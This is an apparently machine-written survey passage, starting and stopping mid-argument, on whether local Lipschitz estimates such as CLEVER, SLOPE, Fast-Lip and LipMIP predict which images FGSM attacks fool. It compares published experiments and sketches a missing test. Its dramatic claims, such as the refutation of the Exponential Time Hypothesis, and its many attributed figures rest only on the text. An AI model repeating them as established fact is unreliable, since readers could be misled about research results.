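Here b sets the spread and c sets the shape (this c is a number, not the predicted class). No value can exceed a, so a can serve as the estimate of the largest gradient norm in the ball. For example, if the 500 maxima lie between 80 and 95, the fitted distribution might end at a = 100. A margin of 2 over class j would then give that class a score of 2/100 = 0.02.

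By extreme value theory, if the rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end point, and the gradient norm must also have one if the Lipschitz constant is finite.

The theory fits ReLU networks imperfectly. Weng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, because it is constant on each linear piece. The maximum of enough samples then equals the largest of these values, and there is no smooth distribution to fit. In practice there are so many pieces that the maxima may look continuous. A statistical test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images on every network they tried. The curve therefore fits the observed maxima,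 but its end point lies beyond them, where there are no data to check it.

The fitted end point can be above or below the true constant, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It is always above the largest sampled gradient norm, because the distribution has to allow for every observed value. If the end point is too low, the CLEVER score is too high, and for some ImageNet images the score exceeded the size of a successful perturbation. Ian Goodfellow later built a counterexample to CLEVER using misleading gradients.

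The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 512,000 gradients for each wrong class. On one graphics card of the time (a GTX 1080 Ti), a batch took 2.9 seconds for the smallest of three ImageNet networks and 8.9 seconds for the largest, so 500 batches would take 24 to 74 minutes per image and class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores. FGSM needs only one gradient and one more evaluation of the network, so running the attack takes far less computation than predicting its result this way.

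### What a radius of 5 means

Weng and colleagues set R to 5 in all their experiments. When R limits the change to each pixel value, as epsilon does in FGSM, every value can move by up to 5, even though black and white differ by only 1. An epsilon of 8/255 is about 160 times smaller.

A value drawn uniformly from a range of width 10 has a one in ten chance of falling between black and white. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so practically no sample is a valid image. If the program clips the values back into range, which the published algorithm doesn't do, about nine in ten end up at the minimum or maximum. Either way, the samples look like noise, and their gradients may have little in common with the gradients along an FGSM step.

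The same radius is less extreme for an attack that limits Euclidean length. A change of length 5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, moves each value by 0.09, about three times an epsilon of 8/255.

When the question is whether FGSM can succeed at an epsilon of 0.03, it is enough to estimate the Lipschitz constant within a radius of 0.03 around the input, because the attack never moves the input farther than that. A larger radius can only make it harder to guarantee safety at that epsilon.

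A large radius also makes the constants of different inputs more alike. With R = 5 in the norm used for FGSM's limit, the ball around any image contains every other valid image. The true local constant of a score difference is then at least its constant over the whole set of images, whichever image is at the centre. If the constants are nearly equal for two images with the same pair of classes, the margin determines which one gets the lower score.

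### Why the CLEVER score is not a Lipschitz estimate

Step 5 of the algorithm divides the margin by the estimated constant, so the CLEVER score is a version of the margin-to-slope ratio. If two images both have a fitted constant of 100 but have margins of 1 and 3, their scores are 0.01 and 0.03 and differ only because of the margin.

When CLEVER scores agree with attack results, this supports using the ratio of the margin to the local Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't show that the constant alone would predict those results. Testing that would require ranking the same inputs by the fitted constant alone and by the margin alone. Weng and colleagues compare CLEVER with an older estimator, SLOPE, but they divide the margin by the constant for both.

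### Output change divided by distance

A more direct estimate comes from evaluating the classifier at pairs of points in the ball, dividing each change in output by the distance between the points, and keeping the largest ratio. This ratio is by definition a lower bound on the local constant. The method needs no gradients, and it can detect a sudden jump in the output even where the gradient is zero on both sides.

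SLOPE, which Wood and Zhang published in 1996, applies extreme value theory to ratios of this kind between sampled points. The resulting constants were far too small for image classifiers. On a handwritten-digit network, with a random wrong class as the target, dividing the margin by the SLOPE constant gave an average safe distance of 0.98, but I-FGSM reached the target class at an average distance of only 0.26.

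Random sampling can greatly underestimate the local Lipschitz constant because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, while those of an FGSM step add up. For a linear score difference with 3,072 equal weights, changing every feature by +ε or −ε at random typically has 1/55 the effect of FGSM. Even the largest estimate from 1,000 random trials would be only about 6% of the true constant.

The size of this error varies widely between images. If the gradient is concentrated in one pixel value, almost any random change of full size measures the full slope, so an image with a true constant of 10 gets an estimate of 10. An image with a true constant of 40 and a gradient spread evenly over 3,072 values gets an estimate of about 2.5. The estimate is lowest, relative to the true constant, for images with many small gradient entries that FGSM can add up.

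The ratio between two distant points can also understate the steepest slope between them, because it averages steep stretches with flatter ones. Khromov and Singh compared the two kinds of lower bound on the training points of a small network. Late in training, the largest gradient norm was 19.4, and the largest ratio between two training points was 8.8.

### Estimates that contain the attack's result

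One can also use an attack to search for the largest output change, instead of sampling at random. This finds much steeper directions, but it is circular if the estimate is meant to predict which inputs are vulnerable to that same attack.

Let m(x) be the margin before an FGSM attack with a given epsilon and m(x′) the margin after it. The estimate is

E = (m(x) − m(x′)) / ε

The attack succeeds when m(x′) is below zero, which is equivalent to E being above m(x)/ε. As long as the attack lowers the margin, the ratio m(x)/E is therefore below ε for every input that FGSM fools and above ε for every input it does not fool. The ratio's AUROC at that ε is 1 for any classifier, so the result carries no information about Lipschitz constants.

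E doesn't show whether an attack succeeded unless the margin is also known. Suppose an attack at an epsilon of 0.03 takes one input's margin from 1 to −0.2 and another's from 2 to 0.5. The values of E are 40 and 50, so E ranks the second input as more vulnerable although only the first attack succeeded. The ratios of the original margin to E are 0.025 and 0.04. This ratio is below epsilon exactly when the attack succeeds, because E is calculated from the same attack. Among inputs with similar margins, a high E mostly just reflects that the attack succeeded.

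Using PGD to compute E and FGSM to test it reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, since PGD also fools most of the inputs that FGSM fools. A fairer test computes E with a much smaller epsilon than the attack it is meant to predict, so that the prediction can fail. The gradient norm at the input avoids this circularity. FGSM uses the signs of the same gradient, but the norm doesn't depend on the classifier's output at the attacked point.

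### Slopes at attacked points

Khromov and Singh computed estimates at attacked points to improve a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Circularity is not a problem for that purpose. They used six convolutional networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10, and attacked the training images with 1,000 steps of PGD within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For each network they recorded the largest slope over the original images, the largest slope over the attacked images, and the largest ratio of output change to distance.

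| Network width | Largest slope, original images | Largest slope, attacked images | Largest output change over distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | 118.2 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | 507.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | 86.8 |

The largest slope rose in three networks, by at most 4.5%, and fell in the other three. The circular estimate was about a fifth below the original slope in every network. But the loss on attacked test images rose sharply.

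These results are compatible because an attack can succeed without reaching a steeper region. A slope of 100 over a distance of 0.5 can change the scores by 50, so following the existing slope may be enough.

The experiment doesn't test whether slopes rank inputs correctly. Each figure is a maximum over the training set and may come from a single image, so the slopes of most other images could have changed a lot without affecting it. The table also covers only one training run per network.

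### Certified upper bounds

Dividing the margin by an upper bound on the local constant gives a robustness guarantee. The simplest upper bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. This product is a global constant, the same for every input, so it can't help rank inputs. It is also extremely loose for deep networks. For ResNet50, Khromov and Singh found that it was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than their lower bound. For a standard transformer, the product doesn't exist because an attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs.

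Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, tightened the product by accounting for the fact that the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. If these directions were random and independent, the bound for a wide network would shrink by a factor of about π for each pair of adjacent layers, but it would still be one number for the whole network.

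Fast-Lip, which Luo and colleagues describe for ReLU networks, computes a separate bound on the local Lipschitz constant for each input. For a given ball around the input, it determines which ReLU units are always on, which are always off, and which could be either. The units that are always on contribute a fixed amount to each gradient entry. For the units that could be either, the method uses whichever combination makes the entry largest, even if no single input in the ball produces that combination.

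Overestimation can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose a gradient entry near input A has a fixed part of 2, plus contributions of +3 and −3 from two undecided units that always switch on together. The entry is always 2, but the method returns a bound of 5 because it treats the first unit as able to switch on without the second. Near input B, the entry is 4 and no units are undecided, so the bound is also 4. The method then wrongly rates A as more sensitive than B. It generally overestimates most for inputs with many undecided units nearby, and the number of these units grows with the radius.

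Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant exactly for ReLU networks in several norms, including the one that matches FGSM. Their method, LipMIP, represents each unit's on or off state as a 0-or-1 variable. It then writes the backpropagation of the gradient as constraints on these variables and uses a standard solver to find the largest gradient norm. The time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect the method to scale to the largest image classifiers. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. But with a fixed time limit, the inputs that are hardest to solve get the loosest bounds, which can change how the inputs rank by estimated constant.

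Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound for one input by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. They also give a test that can confirm the bound equals the true constant, in which case the estimate has no error that could distort a ranking of inputs. The computation is intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLU units, so they first construct a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the input.

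The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues, also a chapter of *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, still describes a trade-off between these methods. Sampling works on large networks and often gives tight estimates, but without a guarantee. Semidefinite and integer programming give much stronger guarantees but require much more computation. The main estimators it covers for whole networks date from 2018 to 2020.

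### Why exact computation is hard

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. Their result concerns the global constant, but the networks they use have no bias terms, so the gradient is the same at x and at any positive multiple of x. Every ball around the zero input therefore has the same constant as the whole space, and the local problem is just as hard there.

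Jordan and Dimakis proved that approximation is hard too if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month. The theorem as originally stated therefore rests on a refuted assumption, although Luo and colleagues still cite it in that form.

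The conclusion holds without assuming ETH. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks, because any such approximation would have to distinguish a constant of zero from a positive one, and even that is NP-hard. The paper's lower bound on the running time for two-layer networks does assume ETH, so its proof would fail if ETH were false.

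The refutation doesn't make the estimates easier to compute in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. The hardness results concern the worst case over all networks, so they don't rule out a fast and accurate method for the networks people train.

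## Experiments that compare estimates with attacks input by input

One backward pass on an image gives both the slope of the loss and the FGSM step, so testing whether the slope predicts the attack's success takes little compute. But there seems to be no published rank correlation or AUROC between a slope-only estimate and one-step FGSM success. The closest experiment attacks only the steepest and flattest images of one test set. Other studies use a score that includes the margin, an attack with many steps, or images that an attacker has already changed.

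### The steepest and flattest digits

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, trained a small ReLU network on MNIST handwritten digits. They computed the slope of the full vector of ten scores, in the Euclidean norm, at each of the 9,760 test images that the network classified correctly. Most slopes were between 2 and 7. They ran FGSM at an epsilon of 0.25 on the 50 images with the largest slopes and the 50 with the smallest.

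| Group | Average slope | FGSM success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steepest images | 6.60 | 100% |
| 50 flattest images | 2.23 | 14% |

The difference is much too large to be chance. Among these 100 images, the AUROC must be at least 0.88, whatever the order within each group. The slope did this well even though it was measured in the wrong norm for FGSM and calculated for all ten scores together.

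Duan and colleagues didn't compute a correlation, although they call the result a strong positive one, and the two groups make up only 1% of the images. The same table could occur with very different AUROCs over all the images. If FGSM fooled 60% of the 9,660 images in between regardless of their slopes, the AUROC would be 0.51. If the slope perfectly separated the vulnerable images from the resistant ones in that middle group, the AUROC would be above 0.99.

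They also don't report the margins of the two groups. If the steep images were also closer to a decision boundary, as Khromov and Singh's small example suggests, part of the difference would come from the margin.

The size of the attack is also unclear. The network received pixel values that had been shifted and then divided by 0.3081. If epsilon applied to these rescaled values, it equaled about 0.077 on the original scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on the original scale, so the two studies' success rates may not be comparable.

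### Gradient size across models and after an attack

Finlay and colleagues argued that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable. They ran two tests, but neither compared each clean image's gradient with the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network on that image, which would be a direct test of the claim.

One study compared whole models, using six versions of a network trained on CIFAR-10. One version had no defence, and the other five were trained with penalties on the size of the loss gradient. For each version, the study measured the average Euclidean slope of the loss over the test images and the median distance at which an attack succeeded. Of the several attacks tested, PGD was generally the most effective in the Euclidean norm.

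| Training | Average slope of the loss | Median attack distance (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| Training on FGSM examples | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Weak penalty on the average gradient | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus a weak penalty on the largest gradient | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Strong penalty on the average gradient, weak on the largest | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Strong penalties on both | 1.02 | 0.52 |

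Finlay and colleagues conclude that the median distance is inversely proportional to the average gradient. If so, the product of the two should be constant across models. It is between 0.17 and 0.21 for the first four models, but 0.57 and 0.53 for the last two, which are the most robust. Those two have steeper losses than models that PGD fools at much smaller distances. Ranking all six models by lowest slope and by largest distance gives a Kendall tau of 0.33.

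They also used the gradients to predict how much a defence would help. For the fourth model in the table, the ratios of average and largest gradients predicted an improvement of 3.4 to 6.4 times over the undefended model, and the actual improvement was 3.4 times. On CIFAR-100, the prediction was 2.8 to 4.1 times and the result was 2.4. But the same method, applied to the last model in the table using the average slope of the loss, would predict an improvement of 1.9 times, and the actual improvement was 5.8 times.

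Even if average slope perfectly predicted median distance across models, that wouldn't show which images are vulnerable within a model. Both figures describe the whole test set, and the images where a model is steepest could still be the ones on which it is hardest to fool.

Their other test used individual images, but its purpose was to detect attacks. They flagged an image as attacked if the gradient of the model's output at that image exceeded 2.45, a threshold meant to flag about 5% of clean images.

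| Images | Share flagged | Median attack distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | none |
| After PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| After the Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| After the Carlini-Wagner attack | 100% | 0.34 |
| After a Carlini-Wagner attack built to avoid detection | 22% | 0.81 |

The Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses numerical optimization to search for a small successful perturbation. The evasive version also penalized ending at a point with a large gradient. It avoided detection 78% of the time, but its median perturbation was more than twice as large.

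These results show that ordinary attacks tend to end in steep regions, but not that they start from steep images, because the detector measures the gradient after the attack. If two clean images have slopes of 1 and 2, and an attack moves both to points with a slope of 3, the detector catches both attacks, whichever image was easier to fool. The detection rates would therefore be the same even if the slopes of the clean images were unrelated to vulnerability.

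*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that also uses the margin. The detector estimates a local Lipschitz constant from the input and a perturbed copy, and it uses gradient ascent on the margin to find a nearby point that the classifier labels more confidently. Its output is again "adversarial" or "clean", so it doesn't rank clean images either.

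### CLEVER scores and attack distances

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER, which divides the margin by an estimated local Lipschitz constant, with two attacks, I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, on 11 networks (four for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet). They skipped misclassified images, and both attacks succeeded on all the others, so each attack gives a distance for every image tested. The averages below are for four of the networks. Distance is the largest change to any pixel value, as in FGSM. MLP means a network with one fully connected hidden layer, and CNN means a seven-layer convolutional network.

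| Network | I-FGSM distance | Carlini-Wagner distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.178 | 0.215 | 0.041 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.288 | 0.455 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

The CLEVER scores correctly rank the MNIST networks as more robust than the CIFAR-10 networks, and the MNIST CNN as more robust than the MNIST MLP. On CIFAR-10, they rank the two networks in the wrong order. The MLP's score is more than twice the CNN's, although both attacks needed a slightly larger perturbation for the CNN.

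A comparison within one network is more relevant to ranking. Weng and colleagues also ran attacks that targeted the least likely class, a random wrong class, or the most likely wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 MLP, the average I-FGSM distance fell from 0.039 for the least likely class to 0.024 for a random class and 0.013 for the most likely one, but the average CLEVER score was 0.014 in all three cases. The score therefore did not separate easy targets from hard ones on this network, even though it includes the margin. It did better on ResNet-50, where it fell from 0.357 to 0.299 and 0.134 as the Euclidean distance found by Carlini-Wagner fell from 0.767 to 0.647 and 0.212.

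CLEVER estimates a distance within which no attack can succeed, so Weng and colleagues checked whether each image's score was below the distance the attacks needed, using 100 images on each of the three ImageNet networks. With Euclidean distance and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the score was below the attack distance for at least 96% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and at least 75% on Inception-v3. With the distance measure that FGSM uses, the score was below the attack distance for every image on all three networks.

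They didn't report this check for the CIFAR-10 MLP. For the most likely wrong class, its average CLEVER score in Euclidean distance was 0.599, more than twice the average distance of 0.262 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed, so some scores must have been too high.

Passing the check says little about ranking. Here are three invented images and two invented scores:

| Image | Attack distance | Score 1 | Score 2 |
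|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.6 |

Score 1 passes the check because it is below the attack distance for every image, but it ranks the images in exactly the reverse order. A constant score of 0.001 would also pass, with an AUROC of 0.5. Score 2 ranks the images perfectly even though it is ten times too high for each one.

The perfect result was especially easy to achieve in FGSM's norm. On the ImageNet networks, CLEVER scores averaged between 0.001 and 0.003, while I-FGSM distances averaged between 0.010 and 0.015. Even if all the scores were tripled, most would probably still be below the attack distances.

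The I-FGSM distances would also be a poor basis for a rank correlation. Weng and colleagues tried eight values of epsilon for each image, starting at 0.01, and kept the one that gave the smallest distance. For the most likely wrong class on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the average distance was 0.010. Nearly every image therefore seems to have received the smallest epsilon, and images with the same distance can't be ranked against each other. The Carlini-Wagner distances vary continuously, and Weng and colleagues plot them beside the CLEVER scores for individual images but don't report a correlation.

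### Random noise around confident images

Aghdam, Heravi and Puig (2017), in *Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured local Lipschitz ratios without the margin. They tested four ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and a residual network) and two networks for German traffic signs, each on 300 images that it classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. They added random noise at a range of distances, with 100 noisy copies at each distance, and compared the change in the network's output with the change in its input.

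After rescaling both changes, they found that the ratio was below 1 in most cases, meaning that the network brought the noisy copies closer to the original. They concluded that the global Lipschitz constant, which can be much larger than 1, may be a poor explanation for adversarial examples.

This study can't show whether the ratio predicts FGSM success, because it uses random noise instead of FGSM. The paper also calls every noisy copy an adversarial example, including those the network still classified correctly. The images are unusually alike too, since the 99% cutoff removed those with small margins. A ratio of 1 also has no special meaning for decisions, because the ratio depends on the rescaling, and a network can shrink every perturbation and still change its decision if the margin is small enough.

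Aghdam and colleagues recorded the distances at which at least one noisy copy of an image changed the decision. They could have tested whether the local ratio predicts vulnerability to random noise, though not to FGSM, by comparing each image's ratio with the smallest such distance.

### Predicting the critical epsilon without a Lipschitz estimate

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, predicted vulnerability to FGSM from classifiers' internal representations rather than from local Lipschitz estimates. For each image, they found the critical epsilon, the smallest FGSM perturbation that changed its classification. They called an image attackable if this was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. They then trained small neural networks to predict these labels from the representations of three image classifiers. They tested the networks on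 new images and a fourth classifier, a wide residual network, that was not used in training.

They used the F1 score to compare the predictor with the fourth classifier's own confidence in its decision. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that belong to the category with the share of the category that is flagged, and it equals 1 for a perfect predictor.

| Task and dataset | Confidence of the attacked classifier | Trained predictor |
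|---|---|---|
| Attackable images, CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| Attackable images, CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| Robust images, CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.435 |
| Robust images, CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.385 |

The trained predictor did better on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. It was much better than confidence at finding images that were robust for all four classifiers, scoring 0.251 against 0.030 on CIFAR-10 and 0.565 against 0.026 on CIFAR-100. Some images therefore resist FGSM across different networks, and a score computed from one network's confidence largely fails to identify them.

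F1 scores are harder to interpret than an AUROC because they depend on how common the category is. If 73% of images are attackable, flagging every image gives an F1 score of 0.84. Raina and Gales also didn't include a gradient norm as a baseline, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would have done better or worse than confidence.

Their most useful result for this question is a comparison between attacks. They ranked images by the perturbation that FGSM needed and by the perturbation that PGD needed, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. This is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, and it is often larger than Kendall's tau on the same data. Depending on the classifier, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.90 and 0.95 on CIFAR-100. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was between 0.82 and 0.95 across both datasets.

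The images that are easy to attack with FGSM are therefore mostly the same ones that are easy to attack with stronger methods, at least on these undefended networks and with a fairly weak PGD attack of eight steps. Studies of stronger attacks are thus relevant to FGSM, but only if they report high correlations. If the FGSM and PGD orders have a correlation of 0.84, a score that has a correlation of 0.95 with the PGD order must have a correlation of at least 0.63 with the FGSM order on the same images. That minimum falls to 0.07 for a score that has a correlation of 0.6 with the PGD order.

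### Margin, slope and curvature on a pedestrian detector

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, September 2026) reports the highest correlation between a score computed on clean images and the effort an attack needs. The paper studies a detector that finds people in street scenes. An attack succeeds if the detector misses at least one person it found in the clean image. The score, Quad-CLEVER, estimates how much the image must change for an attack to succeed.

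For each person, let g be the margin (the logarithm of the detector's confidence minus the logarithm of its threshold), b the Euclidean slope of that margin, and κ the curvature in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The estimated distance is

2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

and the score for the image is the smallest of these distances. With no curvature the formula reduces to g/b, the margin-to-slope ratio. For example, with a margin of 1 and a slope of 10, the distance is 0.1. If the curvature is −50, so that the margin falls faster and faster, the distance is 0.083. If the curvature is 40, the fall slows down and the distance is 0.138. At a curvature of 60 the square root has no real value, because the fitted curve turns upward before it reaches zero.

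Xu and colleagues compared the score with the number of steps before an attack first succeeded. The attacks were PGD and TOG, which is designed for object detectors. The datasets were BDD100K, which contains driving scenes, and EventPed, a harder set of outdoor pedestrian scenes.

| Dataset | Spearman correlation with PGD steps | Spearman correlation with TOG steps |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 0.975 | 0.607 |
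| EventPed | 0.922 | 0.701 |

A separate table in the paper gives slightly higher values for EventPed, 0.929 and 0.735. When the images are grouped by the number of people in them, the correlation with PGD stays high, but the correlation with TOG on BDD100K falls from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effort a TOG attack takes also depends on how the detector's overlapping predictions interact, which a score for the single most vulnerable person doesn't capture.

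A correlation of 0.975 is strong evidence that the local shape of the margin can predict how much effort an attack takes. It doesn't show that the slope alone can, because the score combines three quantities and Xu and colleagues don't report separate correlations for the margin, the slope or the ratio g/b. The outcome they measure also differs from one-step success, because PGD, unlike FGSM, can follow a curved path to the boundary.

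Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found a weaker but still useful relation for text. Their score for each sentence had a Spearman correlation of 0.58, across 184 sentences, with the smallest budget at which a paraphrase changed the classifier's decision. The score predicted whether the decision would change within the median budget with an AUROC of 0.91. So a score can separate easy inputs from hard ones well but order them only moderately well.

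Their results also show that a score may rank inputs fairly well even when its predicted success rate is far too high. Under the linear theory, an attacker could flip about 97% of sentences, but their best search flipped only about 39%. Part of this gap may come from the search, since trying more paraphrases raised the success rate.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the logit margin and the gradient norm that matches FGSM to count the inputs an attack might cause a network to misclassify. But it reports one rate for each training method and doesn't check the prediction for each input.

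### A direct test of slope against one-step success

A direct test needs a local Lipschitz estimate that doesn't include the margin, the result of one-step FGSM on each clean input, and a rank statistic over all the inputs. Each of these studies lacks at least one of these three things.

| Study | Estimate without the margin | One-step FGSM on clean inputs | Rank statistic over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
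| Duan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for 100 inputs | No |
| Finlay and colleagues, detection test | Yes | No | No |
| Weng and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Aghdam and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Raina and Gales | No | Yes | No, F1 scores |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari | No | No | Yes |

The missing experiment could run as follows on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images:

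1. Train several networks from different random starting weights, and for each one keep only the test images that it classifies correctly.
2. At each clean image, compute the margin over the second-highest class and the slope of that margin, using the sum of absolute gradient entries. Compute the slope of the loss as well.
3. Estimate the local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points around the image, within a radius equal to the epsilon of the attack.
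4. Compute the FGSM direction once for each image, then increase epsilon in small steps and record where the decision first changes. Continue to the largest epsilon, because the attack may fail again after it has succeeded.
5. Calculate the Kendall tau between each estimate and the critical epsilon, and the AUROC at several values of epsilon chosen in advance.
6. Repeat step 5 for the margin alone and for the margin-to-slope ratio.

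*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) does something similar to step 4, raising epsilon from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 to find the smallest successful FGSM perturbation. Those steps would be too coarse here. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network of Finlay and colleagues, the median perturbation found by the strongest attack they tried was only 0.0027 in FGSM's norm. FGSM probably needs somewhat larger perturbations, but many images would still share the same few values of epsilon. Steps of 0.0001 up to 0.1 would take the same number of evaluations and separate the images much better. Images on which FGSM never succeeds within this range would be tied as the most resistant.

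AUROC is also noisier when measured on fewer images. If half the images are vulnerable, a score with no predictive value will usually have an AUROC within about 0.01 of 0.5 on 10,000 images, but it can easily be 0.1 away on 100 images. Weng and colleagues used 100 images for each ImageNet network, which would be too few to detect a weak relation.

Step 6 shows whether the slope is useful alone or only with the margin. If the slope's AUROC were near 0.5 and the ratio's were near 1, a local Lipschitz estimate would be useful only as the ratio's denominator. If the slope and the margin both had high AUROCs, the test would also have to compare images with similar margins.

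With 1,000 values of epsilon, the attack needs only one gradient and 1,000 evaluations per image, or about 10 million evaluations for each network. A first version would need even less computation. Duan and colleagues already had the slopes of all 9,760 digits, so they could have calculated an AUROC for the whole set by running FGSM once on each of the 9,660 digits they left out.

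## Experiments on the decision margin as an alternative explanation

Duan and colleagues found that FGSM success differed between steep and flat digits, but part of that difference may come from the decision margin. How well slope seems to predict attack success depends on how slope and margin vary together across inputs.

### How the margin can create, hide or reverse a correlation

Taking logarithms turns the margin-to-slope ratio into a difference:

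log(critical ε) ≈ log(margin) − log(slope)

At a fixed margin, doubling the slope halves the predicted critical epsilon, but margins differ across a test set. Suppose the log margins have twice the standard deviation of the log slopes. The table shows the resulting correlations with vulnerability, measured as minus the log of the critical epsilon.

| Correlation between log margin and log slope | Steep slope and vulnerability | Small margin and vulnerability |
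|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.89 |

The slope has the same effect on the critical epsilon in every row. If steep inputs tend to have small margins, the slope's apparent effect also includes the margin's. If they tend to have large margins, the two effects oppose each other. The effects cancel when the correlation between slope and margin is 0.5, and at 0.8 the steepest inputs are on average the hardest to fool. The margin predicts the critical epsilon well in every row because it varies more than the slope. If slopes varied twice as much as margins, the values in the last two columns would swap.

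In a linear two-class model, the margin has the same slope at every input, but the slope of the loss is larger where the margin is smaller. An estimate of the loss's slope therefore ranks inputs perfectly by vulnerability.

Estimates based on probabilities have the same problem. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) defines local sensitivity as the average change in the class probabilities under random perturbations. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 8 to 7 changes the probability by 0.0006, but a fall from 1 to 0 changes it by 0.23. The input with a margin of 1 therefore looks about 400 times as sensitive as the input with a margin of 8, although both margins fell by the same amount.

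### Ranking by the logit margin alone

Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the logit margin alone predicts vulnerability. They call a model margin-consistent if its logit margin ranks inputs in the same order as the input margin. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every epsilon, some cutoff on the logit margin separates vulnerable from resistant inputs. If the logit margin ranks two inputs in the wrong order, then at some epsilon only the one with the larger logit margin is vulnerable, and any cutoff that flags it also flags the resistant one.

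The experiments covered 19 models on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, all adversarially trained, which means their training included attacked images. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. The FAB attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, was used to estimate input margins on all 10,000 test images, with no limit on the size of the change.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the input margin, so the paper checked its estimates against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For each model, it calculated the share of images that the model classified correctly with an estimated input margin above 8/255. This share differed from the model's accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

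The table compares the logit margin with these estimates. The last column gives the share of resistant images that a cutoff wrongly flags as vulnerable when it correctly flags 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Models | Kendall tau | AUROC at 8/255 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 models | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
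| DI0 (CIFAR-10) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| XU80 (CIFAR-10) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |

The logit margin therefore ranked inputs well in 30 of the 32 models. Tau didn't depend on how robust the model was. XU80 had the third-highest accuracy under attack of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, at 64%, while a CIFAR-100 model with only 19% accuracy under attack had a tau of 0.83. The result also held for ten CIFAR-10 models trained against Euclidean perturbations (tau of 0.66 to 0.80) and five ImageNet models (0.63 to 0.78).

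These figures are for the input margin, not for FGSM. They also include images that the model misclassified before any attack, which make up between 26% and 46% of the test set for the CIFAR-100 models. Such an image counts as vulnerable if a small change alters the model's decision, even though the decision was already wrong. If misclassified images tend to have small margins of both kinds, including them would raise tau.

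### How much the slope could add

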